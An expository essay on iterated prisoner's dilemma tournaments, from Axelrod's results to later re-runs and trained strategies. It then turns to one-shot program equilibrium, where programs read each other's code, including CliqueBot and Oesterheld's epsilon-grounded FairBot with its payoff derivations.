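# Lessons from iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments for designing transparent cooperative agents

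## The repeated game and the program game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation are usually credited with discovering the game. In early 1950, they had two colleagues play it a hundred times. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

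Two changes to the rules make cooperation possible even for players who care only about their own payoff. One is to have the same two players meet repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did before. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments of this version between computer programs around 1980, and concluded that a program does well if it is nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. The other change is to have the players meet only once, but each act through a computer program that can read the other player's program.

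### A single round

van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in *Program Equilibrium*, tell the prisoners' story with numbers. The crime carries five years. To cooperate is to stay silent, and to defect is to give evidence against the other prisoner. If both stay silent, each serves two years for lack of evidence. If both talk, each serves four. If only one talks, that one walks free and the other serves all five. Counting the years each prisoner avoids gives this table, with the row player's payoff first.

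| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard names. A lone defector gets the temptation T = 5, two cooperators get the reward R = 3 each, two defectors get the punishment P = 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S = 0. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, and a player can see this from their own payoffs alone. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

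The donation game is a simpler version of the prisoner's dilemma that makes some of the later arithmetic easier. A cooperator gives up c and the other player gains b, with b larger than c. If b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator loses 1. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described nearly the same game in his interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*: each player either raises his own payoff by 1 or raises a stranger's by 3. His version adds 1 to every payoff, which doesn't change the incentives. In the donation game, a player always gains exactly c by defecting, whatever the other player does, whereas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the gain is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

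### Many rounds

Repetition does not help, at least in theory, if both players know when the game will end. The last round is then an ordinary single dilemma, so both defect in it. Since nothing they do in the second-to-last round can alter that, they defect there too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. Knowing an upper limit on the number of rounds is enough to start the argument. (People in long experiments mostly ignore it until the last few rounds.)

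Theorists therefore usually leave the end open. After each round the game goes on with a continuation probability δ, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ): two if δ is 0.5, ten if δ is 0.9. A strategy for this game is a rule that picks a move after every possible history. Three simple ones come up constantly:

- Always-defect defects in every round.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, and from then on defects forever.
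- Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Suppose the other player uses grim trigger. Cooperating throughout earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 5, but the other player will never cooperate again, so every later round is worth at most 1 and the expected total is at most 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperation does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2. The general threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). For the donation game it is c/b, or one third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that John Nash noticed that grim trigger is an equilibrium strategy when he commented on a draft of Flood's report.

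Tit for tat threatens a milder punishment and needs a higher chance of future rounds to deter defection. A player can defect once, cooperate in the next round while tit for tat defects in return, and then go back to earning 3 a round. The player earns 5 and then 0 in the two rounds that differ, instead of 3 in each. The second round happens only with probability δ, so deviating is unprofitable when 5 ≤ 3 + 3δ, or δ ≥ 2/3. In the donation game the threshold stays at one third.

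Neither calculation shows that players will cooperate, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at any δ. Repetition lets players respond to each other's moves, which works only because they see past moves and may meet the same partner again.

However, the players see only the moves. A player who wants to know the other's rule has to infer it from behaviour, which can be slow. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, mentions an entry in Axelrod's tournament, by J. Graaskamp, that tried to recognise its own twin and needed the first 56 moves to do so.

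### One round between programs

In a single round, each prisoner would like to say "I'll cooperate if he will", as van der Hoek and colleagues put it, but it is hard to give that sentence a definite meaning. If one player's rule is "do the same as the other" and the other's is "do the opposite", no pair of moves satisfies both. If both rules are "do the same", mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy them equally well. Trust is also a problem, because a player who has announced a conditional intention still does better by ignoring it when the time comes.

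Writing the rule down as a program deals with much of this. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined two programmers who each decide whether to open private disk space to public use. Each would like the other to open up while keeping his own space closed, so the choice is a prisoner's dilemma. Each submits a program, written in an agreed language, to make the choice. A computer runs both programs, giving each the full text of the other as input, and each program outputs one action, cooperate or defect. The programmers receive the payoffs for that pair of actions, and the game ends. Neither program sees the other's output before producing its own, and neither programmer can step in after submitting.

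This is a program game. A program in it may use the opponent's text in any way the language allows. Oesterheld gives the example of a program that cooperates if the fifth character is an "a", though nobody would have a reason to submit it. A program may also ignore the text, like the one that always cooperates and the one that always defects, which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call CooperateBot and DefectBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The rules must ensure that every program reaches a decision. Tennenholtz did this with a language that has no loops, and Howard with a time limit.

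For the programmers, the program game is an ordinary game in which the available choices are programs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of that game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither programmer could gain by submitting a different one.

The standard first example is a program that Barasz and colleagues named CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The payoffs when each player chooses from three programs are as follows.

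| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 3 each. If one programmer submits any other program instead, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the new program earns at most 1. Neither programmer can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

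Defection is still dominant in the underlying game. But the dominance argument compares two moves while holding the other player's move fixed, and a programmer facing CliqueBot cannot hold it fixed, because replacing one's own program changes the text that CliqueBot reads and so changes what it does. Mutual defection by two DefectBots is also still an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that any equilibrium in which the players of the original game choose definite moves carries over to programs that make those moves without reading the other program.

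Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, credit this idea to R. P. McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988, Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004. McAfee's article was unpublished, and Howard learned of it only when his own paper was about to go to press. Tennenholtz named the concept and proved a folk theorem extending it to other games.

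Howard had to solve a problem that is not visible in Tennenholtz's notation, which is how a program that receives only its opponent's text can compare that text with its own. The program cannot store a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard instead wrote the program in two parts, a set of instructions followed by a quotation of those instructions. The program checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted words and then repeats them in quotation marks. Any text that passes must be identical to the program's own. Howard printed a working version in BASIC and gave the name MIRROR to the strategy of cooperating only with an identical program.

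He also worked out how MIRROR would fare in an imaginary tournament in which five copies of it and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. With his payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each defector scores 9 points and each MIRROR 13. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the scores would be 9 and 17. Howard argued that a program could compare only the subroutine each side uses for the prisoner's dilemma, so two programs could differ in everything else and still cooperate. This was his reply to the complaint that two copies of one program are really a single player and so face no dilemma. He added that a modified version of the trick yields two programs that recognise each other but not themselves, so the cooperators need not be related at all.

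### One extra space

Suppose two programmers submit CliqueBot, and one types an extra space in the code. The space doesn't change the logic, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and the programmers get 1 each instead of 3. Oesterheld gives another example in the interview with Filan, in which one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate". These two programs also defect against each other.

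Two copies of the version with the extra space would have cooperated with each other and formed their own equilibrium, as would two copies of any other variant. The programmers therefore have to agree beforehand on one exact text, which is feasible if they can talk but much harder if they work separately, perhaps years apart, on programs that also do other things. Howard foresaw a population split into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against near-identical neighbours, and remarked that this is "scarcely unknown in the real world". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but Barasz and colleagues object that someone must then decide in advance which texts to include.

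Van der Hoek and colleagues consider a program that compares behaviour instead of text, cooperating if the opponent's program computes the same function as its own, but they judge such a general test unrealistic. Even a perfect test would not make the two CliqueBots cooperate with each other. As Filan notes in the interview, they behave differently, since each cooperates with a text that the other rejects. A programmer mostly just needs to know whether the opponent will cooperate with this particular program.

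### Running the opponent, or proving things about it

A program can find out what its opponent will do by simulation, which means running the opponent's code with its own code as the input. Cooper and colleagues point out that this is easy to implement and works even on code that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network.

Alternatively, a program can search for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperate only if it finds one. Barasz and colleagues show that two programs of this kind can cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages, but proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible in practice.

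The simplest simulating program runs its opponent and copies the result, but it never finishes when it plays another program like itself. It does finish against simpler opponents, cooperating with CooperateBot and defecting against DefectBot. It also defects against CliqueBot, which defects because the program's code differs from its own. When two of these simulating programs, A and B, play each other, A chooses its move by running a copy of B with A's code as input. That copy must also choose a move, so it runs a copy of A, which runs another copy of B, and so on. Each copy waits for the result of the one it started, so none of them ever produces a move.

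A time limit ends the computation but does not produce cooperation. Suppose each program simulates its opponent for a fixed number of steps and defects if the simulation hasn't finished by then. If the limits are equal, neither simulation can finish in time, because the simulated program needs at least that many steps for its own simulation, so both programs defect. If one limit is much larger, the program with the smaller limit still runs out of time and defects, and the other correctly predicts this and defects too.

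*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids the regress with a small change that makes the program resemble tit for tat. The resemblance suggests that Axelrod's advice might carry over to programs, but that advice came from players who met for many rounds and could see only each other's moves. The programs can read each other's code but meet only once, so they have no later round in which to retaliate or forgive. It is unclear how much of the advice still holds for them.

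## What Axelrod's tournaments found and how far it still holds

Axelrod set up his first tournament because he could find little advice on how to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma well. Most experiments recorded the choices of people who were new to the game, and much of the theory dealt with versions altered to remove the dilemma. For *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) asked people who had published on the game to write programs, and had the programs play each other.

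### The two tournaments

Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists submitted fourteen programs. Axelrod added a fifteenth, RANDOM, which cooperates half the time. Every program played five games against each of the others and against a copy of itself. Each game lasted exactly 200 moves, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 or 0 per move, and the program with the highest average score per game won. Two programs score 600 each if both always cooperate and 200 each if both always defect.

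Tit for tat won with 504 points. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport had submitted it, and it was the shortest program in the field.

| Rank | Entry | Nice? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tit for tat (Anatol Rapoport) | Yes | 504 |
| 2 | Tideman and Chieruzzi | Yes | 500 |
| 7 | Friedman (grim trigger) | Yes | 473 |
| 8 | Davis | Yes | 472 |
| 9 | Graaskamp | No | 401 |
| 10 | Downing | No | 391 |
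| 12 | Joss | No | 304 |
| 15 | RANDOM | No | 276 |

The entrants knew how long the games would be, so by backward induction from the last round, their programs should have defected throughout. Eight of the fourteen instead avoided defecting first, at least until the last two moves, and Axelrod classified these as "nice."

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a second tournament, with 62 entries from six countries, plus RANDOM. All the entrants had received a detailed analysis of the first tournament. Axelrod had advertised in magazines for users of small computers, and the entrants ranged from a ten-year-old to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. To stop anyone planning for the last move, the rules gave every move a 0.00346 chance of ending the game, so the continuation probability δ was 0.99654. In practice, Axelrod drew five game lengths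 in advance and used them for every pair. They averaged 151 moves, so unbroken cooperation earned 453 points. Anyone could have submitted tit for tat, but only Rapoport did. It won again with 434.7 points, ahead of Danny Champion's entry with 433.9.

### The evidence for the four properties

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. He had the most evidence for niceness. In the first tournament, the eight nice entries took the top eight places, and the lowest of them scored 71 points more than the best of the others. In the second, fourteen of the top fifteen entries were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen. The correlation between niceness and score was 0.58. Nice programs did well largely because they played each other. In the first tournament, each scored about 600 points against every other nice program, and there were enough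 of them to raise one another's averages.

Paul Harrington's program, which came eighth in the second tournament, was the only one near the top that defected first. It played much like tit for tat until move 37, then defected more and more often unless the other player retaliated at once. Axelrod also simulated what would happen if programs multiplied in proportion to their scores, and tit for tat led throughout. Harrington's program spread for about 200 generations, while there were still weak programs to exploit, but declined as they disappeared and was extinct by the thousandth generation.

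The case for retaliation comes mainly from the second tournament. Axelrod had worked out that tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first. He had mailed it to prospective entrants as the sample program, but nobody submitted it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it finished 24th. That tournament also included programs such as David Gladstein's TESTER, which defects on the first move. If the other player ever defects, TESTER cooperates once and plays tit for tat from then on. Otherwise it cooperates twice and then defects on every other move. Tit for two tats never punishes this pattern because it never includes two defections in a row. TESTER finished only 46th, but it lowered the lenient programs' scores.

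Forgiveness matters because a single defection can set off repeated retaliation. Johann Joss's entry in the first tournament was tit for tat with one change: after the other player cooperated, it still defected 10% of the time. In one game against tit for tat, it first did this on move 6. Tit for tat retaliated on move 7, Joss's program retaliated on move 8, and the two kept defecting in turn. Another unprovoked defection on move 25 started a second series of alternating defections, so both programs defected on every remaining move. Joss's program won by 241 to 236, but each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

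The evidence that clarity helped was indirect. Axelrod argued that tit for tat is easy to recognise, and that a player who recognises it will see that cooperating with it earns the most points. Leslie Downing's program in the first tournament fits this account. It estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate after it had cooperated and after it had defected, and chose its moves accordingly. Both estimates started at one half, which implied that defecting would not make the other player less likely to cooperate, so the program always defected on the first two moves. Tit for tat's replies soon corrected the estimates, and the two programs averaged 597 points each. Six of the other seven nice programs reacted in ways that left Downing's program defecting, and they averaged between 158 and 309 points against it. Those games strongly affected the order of the top eight.

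Based on his findings, Axelrod later advised players not to be envious, not to be the first to defect, to reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever. The last warning was about programs like Downing's, which drew elaborate and often wrong conclusions about the other player. Three revised versions of Downing's program entered the second tournament, and TESTER exploited all three.

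The warning about envy reflects the fact that tit for tat won two tournaments even though it can never outscore its partner in a game. Because it repeats the partner's moves one round late, it ends the game having defected exactly as often as the partner, or once less if the partner defected on the last move. With Axelrod's payoffs, it therefore either ties or loses by five points, as it did against Joss's program.

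### Changing the rules

A win in one tournament might owe a lot to how the organiser set it up. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, went back to the scores from the first tournament and asked who would have won under other reasonable rules. (Amnon Rapoport, the first author, had co-written the entry that finished sixth. He is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit for tat.)

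They first tried a two-stage tournament, in which the fifteen programs were split into three groups of five and the group winners met in a final. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit for tat won its group 42.1% of the time, more often than any other program, but it won only 11.0% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0%, and the one by Stein and Amnon Rapoport won 24.8%. Together, the eight nice programs won 99.7% of the tournaments.

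In the finals, the two programs that overtook tit for tat each beat it by 600 to 595, the result of cooperating for 198 moves and then defecting on the last two. Nice programs otherwise score almost the same. When Rapoport and colleagues had only the eight nice programs play, tit for tat tied for last place, but the published totals for all eight lie within about five points of each other, out of roughly 4,790. Tit for tat's poor showing therefore depends heavily on the announced last move, which Axelrod had already removed from his second tournament.

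Their second change was to count games won instead of points. By that count, tit for tat comes last, with no wins. Across the whole field, the rankings by games won and by points were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more games tended to score fewer points. This supports Axelrod's warning about envy, provided the player wants points.

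Rapoport and colleagues also suspected that the payoffs matter. If the temptation payoff were 200 and the sucker's payoff −200, with 1 for mutual cooperation and −1 for mutual defection, a single defection could wipe out the gains from a long run of cooperation. They conjectured that tit for tat might not win a tournament with these payoffs, but they did not run one. They cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

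### Running the second tournament again

The programs from the first tournament are lost, but the Fortran code for the second tournament's entries survives. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original functions running on modern machines and played the tournament 25,000 times, using the same five game lengths each time.

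Tit for tat won 63.2% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, which had come third in Axelrod's single run, won 31.4%. It plays much like tit for tat but has ways of getting out of mutual and alternating defection. Every 25 moves it also checks how cooperative the other player has been, and it starts defecting if that player looks random or very hostile. Tit for tat was therefore the most likely winner in Axelrod's field, but another entry could easily have won. Near the top, Champion's entry fell furthest, from second place to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found that its surviving code fails to reset a variable between games, though they could not tell whether the bug had affected the original result.

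Knight and colleagues then added new strategies to the original field. They drew these from the Axelrod-Python library, an open-source collection of strategies for the game, which holds 209 that were not in the original field. They worked out the result of adding every possible set of one to four of them, nearly 79 million tournaments in all. Tit for tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four.

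Tit for tat did much worse when all 209 additional programs joined at once. In that field of 272, the best of the original programs was Borufsen's, in 16th place. The original field had been friendlier. Its programs cooperated on 75% of their moves, compared with 63% in the larger field, and many entrants had designed them with tit for tat in mind.

### Trained strategies

Machine training produced eleven of the fifteen strategies that finished ahead of Borufsen's. Most come from *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017). The most successful of these is a lookup table that lists a move for each of the 64 possible combinations of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the table that scored best against a large pool of opponents. Harper and colleagues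 also trained neural networks and finite state machines in similar ways.

They entered the trained strategies in a tournament of 176 strategies with games of 200 moves, and repeated it 50,000 times. The eleven highest scorers were all trained, led by the lookup table with 2.955 points a move. Tit for tat did not win once. The trained strategies had an advantage because they played many of the opponents they had trained against.

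Even so, the success of the trained strategies weakens the advice not to be too clever. Downing's program had to learn about each opponent during the game, and it lost points through its early mistakes. The trained strategies did most of their learning beforehand, so they could respond to an opponent's first few moves without experimenting.

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper varied the field of competitors by drawing 11,400 random groups of 3 to 195 strategies from the same library. Each group played four tournaments, one for each combination of random errors or no errors and a fixed or unpredictable ending, for a total of 45,600 tournaments. Harper and colleagues had trained ten of the fifteen best strategies in the standard tournaments. Tit for tat did not make the top fifteen in any of the four types, and no strategy ranked first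 in all of them.

In most types of tournament, the winner tended to cooperate about as often as the average strategy in its tournament. The right amount of cooperation therefore depends on who else is playing. Glynatsi and colleagues revised Axelrod's advice accordingly. They still recommend niceness, at least in long games or games without errors. They also still recommend reciprocity, with quicker retaliation when games are short and more generosity when moves can go wrong. But they don't object to cleverness, they favour a little envy, and they advise players to adjust to how cooperative the other players are.

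### A team of entries

A 2004 tournament marking twenty years of work since Axelrod's showed how much the winner can depend on which programs enter. It had 223 programs, and its rules let competitors submit more than one. A team from the University of Southampton submitted about 60. Each began with a set sequence of moves so the others could recognise it. When two of them met, one cooperated from then on while the other defected, so a few chosen programs collected the temptation payoff from all the rest, which acted as helpers. The helpers defected against outsiders. Southampton's chosen programs took the top three places, and many of the helpers finished near the bottom.

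This advantage can be large. If a quarter of the field are helpers, a chosen program earns 5 points a move from each of them after the opening moves, while an outsider earns at most 1. If the two do equally well against everyone else, the chosen program leads by at least one point a move on average. By comparison, tit for tat's average lead over Borufsen's program in the re-runs of Axelrod's second tournament was less than 0.02.

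In repeated play, a program can recognize partners by their opening moves, roughly as Howard's MIRROR did by comparing texts, but this is of little use when none of its partners are competing. Handshake, a strategy that works this way, outscored its opponent in about 150 of its 175 matches in the tournament that Harper and colleagues ran, but still missed the top fifteen on points.

### What is left of each property

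Of Axelrod's findings, the value of niceness has held up best. The top three strategies in Harper and colleagues' tournament never defected first. In the standard tournaments that Glynatsi and colleagues ran, strategies that reliably kept cooperating after mutual cooperation tended to rank higher (a correlation of 0.50). The exceptions mostly involve how the game ends. Two strategies that know the length of the game and defect in the last two rounds reached the top fifteen, and some uncooperative strategies won when a game could stop at any moment. Axelrod had said that niceness stops being an advantage when the players are unlikely to meet again.

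The evidence also supports retaliation. Strategies that often cooperated right after mutual defection tended to rank lower (a correlation of 0.41), as did those that often cooperated after the other player had exploited them (0.23). The best of the trained strategies cooperate with everyone at first and retaliate quickly against opponents that defect.

How much a strategy should forgive is less settled. Axelrod concluded from the performance of tit for two tats that the right amount depends on the other strategies in the tournament, and later results support this. Fool Me Once, which defects forever after the other player's second defection, came 14th of the 176 strategies in Harper and colleagues' tournament. Forgiveness is more useful when players sometimes make the wrong move by accident.

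The strategy that came tenth there remembers only the previous round, so its rule consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of that round. After mutual cooperation it always cooperates. If it cooperated and the other player defected, it cooperates 52% of the time, which is more forgiving than tit for tat. After mutual defection it cooperates 12% of the time. If it defected and the other player cooperated, it always defects again, whereas tit for tat would go back to cooperating, so once it retaliates it keeps defecting at least until the other player defects too.

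That last habit is a mild form of the envy Axelrod warned against. Glynatsi and colleagues recommend a little envy because strategies ranked somewhat better the closer they came to extortion, which means keeping the other player's gains below one's own. But in Harper and colleagues' tournament, always-defect and several outright extortion strategies were among those that beat the most opponents, and none of them reached the top fifteen on points.

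Clarity has the least evidence behind it. None of these studies measured how easily an opponent could work out what a strategy was doing, and Axelrod found no link between the length of a program and its score. Many of the strategies that now win are neural networks, 16-state machines and 64-entry tables, which would be hard to work out from 200 moves. However, clarity can help only against opponents that model the other player and adapt to it, as Downing's program does, and most programs in these tournaments follow fixed rules instead.

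## Tit for tat rewritten as a one-shot program

Tit for tat copies its opponent's previous move, but a one-shot game has no previous move to copy. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot instead simulates its opponent and copies what it does in the simulation, except that with a small probability ε it cooperates without running one.

### Running the program by hand

The whole program fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

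```
ε-grounded FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return opponent(ε-grounded FairBot)
```

The last line runs the opponent's code with the ε-grounded FairBot's own code as input and returns the resulting action. Without the line about ε, this would be the simple simulating program that never finishes when it plays another like itself. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) supplies the randomness by giving the program an endless string of random bits. If ε is 1/128, the program cooperates without simulating the opponent when the first seven bits are all 0.

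Suppose ε is 0.01 and the opponent is CooperateBot. In one game out of a hundred, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates without running its opponent. In the other ninety-nine, it runs CooperateBot and copies its move, which is to cooperate. It therefore always cooperates, and both programs earn 3.

Against DefectBot, the ε-grounded FairBot copies a defection in 99% of games, and both programs earn 1. In the remaining 1%, FairBot cooperates and earns 0, while DefectBot earns 5. On average, the ε-grounded FairBot earns 0.99 and DefectBot earns 1.04.

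Suppose two ε-grounded FairBots, A and B, play each other. A makes a random draw and most likely has to simulate B, so it runs a copy of B with A's code as input. If the copy of B also has to simulate, it runs a copy of A. If that copy's draw falls in the 1%, it cooperates immediately, so the copy of B cooperates, and so does A. A longer chain would give the same result, because it can end only when a copy cooperates without simulating, and every copy above it returns the same action. The real B runs a separate chain with its own random draws, which probably has a different length but also ends in cooperation. Both programs therefore cooperate every time and earn 3 each.

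So although a copy rarely cooperates outright, all of the cooperation between the two programs starts there.

The programs still cooperate if their texts differ, for example because one programmer adds a space, rearranges the code or chooses a different ε. Oesterheld notes that one program can even have an ε of zero, since the other's random draws are enough to end the chain. But CliqueBot still defects against the ε-grounded FairBot, which usually defects in return.

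The ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with programs that base their moves on proofs. The easiest case is a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too." The proof is short because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move. Oesterheld showed that the proof-based FairBot also cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot, though the argument is longer.

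He had to adjust a third program, PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues had designed to avoid cooperating with programs that cooperate unconditionally. PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. The ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only with probability 1 − ε, so a PrudentBot that requires certainty defects against it. The two cooperate if PrudentBot requires a probability of no more than 1 − ε.

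### Levels of simulation as rounds

Each copy ends the chain with probability ε and otherwise adds another simulation. The chance that the chain contains at least n simulations is therefore (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. An endless chain is possible in principle but has probability zero, like a coin landing tails forever. With ε at 0.01, about half of all chains stop within 68 simulations. Roughly 0.7% reach 500, and about one in 23,000 reaches 1,000.

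Adding up these chances for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the average number of simulations:

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε

For ε = 0.01, a chain averages 99 simulations. Each of the two real programs has its own chain, so a game averages 198 simulations.

The chain resembles a repeated game. The innermost copy, like a player in the first round, has no earlier move to respond to, and it cooperates as tit for tat does. The copy that ran it repeats that move, as tit for tat does in the second round. The real program moves last, and only its move counts towards the payoffs.

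| | Tit for tat | ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| **With nothing to respond to** | Cooperates in the first round | Cooperates outright with probability ε |
| **Otherwise** | Copies the opponent's previous move | Copies the opponent's simulated move |
| **Chance of going on** | δ for another round | 1 − ε for another simulation |
| **Average length beyond the first step** | δ/(1 − δ) rounds | (1 − ε)/ε simulations |

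If this comparison is right, ε should correspond to 1 − δ, the chance that a repeated game stops after any given round. We can check this using the incentives.

### When defection does not pay

The opponent receives the ε-grounded FairBot's code in both the simulation and the real game, so it cooperates with the same probability in each. It therefore cannot cooperate in the simulation and then reliably defect in the real game.

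The program would lose this protection if it tested its opponent in some other way. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers a program that avoids long chains of simulation by checking whether its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. An opponent can pass this test by cooperating only with programs that ignore their input, and still defect against the program that ran the test, because that program does look at its input.

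The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability y = ε + (1 − ε)x. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the opponent's average payoff is

3xy + 5(1 − x)y + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 − x + 4y − xy.

Substituting for y gives

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)x − (1 − ε)x².

At x = 1 this equals 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. The slope with respect to x is 3 − 5ε − 2(1 − ε)x, which decreases as x increases and equals 1 − 3ε at x = 1. If ε is at most 1/3, the payoff therefore rises all the way to x = 1, and no opponent can do better than to cooperate with certainty. Two ε-grounded FairBots are then a program equilibrium.

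If ε is above 1/3, the opponent does better by defecting some of the time. At ε = 0.4, for example, its best strategy is to defect in one game out of six, which earns it an average of about 3.02.

The comparison with tit for tat is easiest to see for an opponent that defects very rarely. Each defection gains it 2 points, because it earns 5 instead of 3. But the simulated opponent defects equally often, and the ε-grounded FairBot copies each simulated defection with probability 1 − ε. The opponent loses 3 points each time this happens, so defecting gains it nothing overall if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2. This is tit for tat's condition, 3δ ≥ 2, with 1 − ε in place of δ, so the threshold of δ ≥ 2/3 becomes ε ≤ 1/3.

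The match also holds for an opponent that always defects. DefectBot earns 1 + 4ε against the ε-grounded FairBot, which is at most 3 when ε is at most 1/2. In the repeated game, always defecting against tit for tat is unprofitable when δ is at least 1/2. In both settings, occasional defection is harder to deter than constant defection.

The bound depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld's 2022 note uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which come from adding one point to each payoff in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. The opponent then earns 1 − x + 3y, which rises with x as long as ε is no more than 2/3. Oesterheld states this same bound, and it corresponds to tit for tat's threshold of one third in the donation game.

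### Converting other strategies

The same method works for any repeated-game strategy that has an opening move and afterwards depends only on the opponent's last move. With probability ε, the program plays the opening move. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and responds to the simulated move as the strategy would to a real one. Oesterheld calls this program an ε-grounded πBot, where π stands for the strategy.

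In the prisoner's dilemma, two numbers describe such a strategy's responses: the probability p of cooperating after the opponent cooperated, and the probability q of cooperating after it defected. Tit for tat is (1, 0). The online introduction *direct reciprocity* lists several others, including a "generous reciprocator" with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3. Suppose we turn that strategy into a program with a cooperative opening move and ε = 0.01. It cooperates about 90% of the time with CooperateBot and 31% of the time with DefectBot. Against a copy of itself, its probability of cooperating, y, has to satisfy

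y = 0.01 + 0.99 × (0.9y + 0.3(1 − y)),

which gives about 0.76. Two players using the strategy in a very long repeated game would settle at 0.75, so the program behaves much like the strategy it came from. (The opening move matters more for tit for tat itself. If it were defection instead of cooperation, two copies of the program would always defect.)

The method also covers other two-player games, including games with more than two moves. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld mentions strategies that respond to each move with a slightly more cooperative one. For example, if players can choose any level of cooperation from 0 to 10, such a strategy could open at 0 and then always go one level above the opponent's last move, up to the maximum. In the program version, the innermost copy plays 0, the next plays 1, and so on. With ε at 0.01, two such programs would each reach level 10 in about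 90% of one-shot games.

Oesterheld proved that these programs inherit properties of the strategies they are based on. One is exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can earn than the player using the strategy. Tit for tat loses to a constant defector only in the first round, where it earns 0 and the defector earns 5. After that, both earn 1 per round. If δ is 0.99, the game lasts 100 rounds on average, so tit for tat earns 99 points on average and the defector 104. Dividing by 100 gives 0.99 and 1.04 per round. The ε-grounded FairBot and DefectBot earn the same amounts on average in their single game when ε is 0.01.

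An opponent that cooperates with probability x earns on average 5ε(1 − x) more than the ε-grounded FairBot. This advantage is largest, at 5ε, when the opponent always defects, and it is never negative. The ε-grounded FairBot therefore never outscores an opponent on average, just as tit for tat never finishes a game ahead of its partner.

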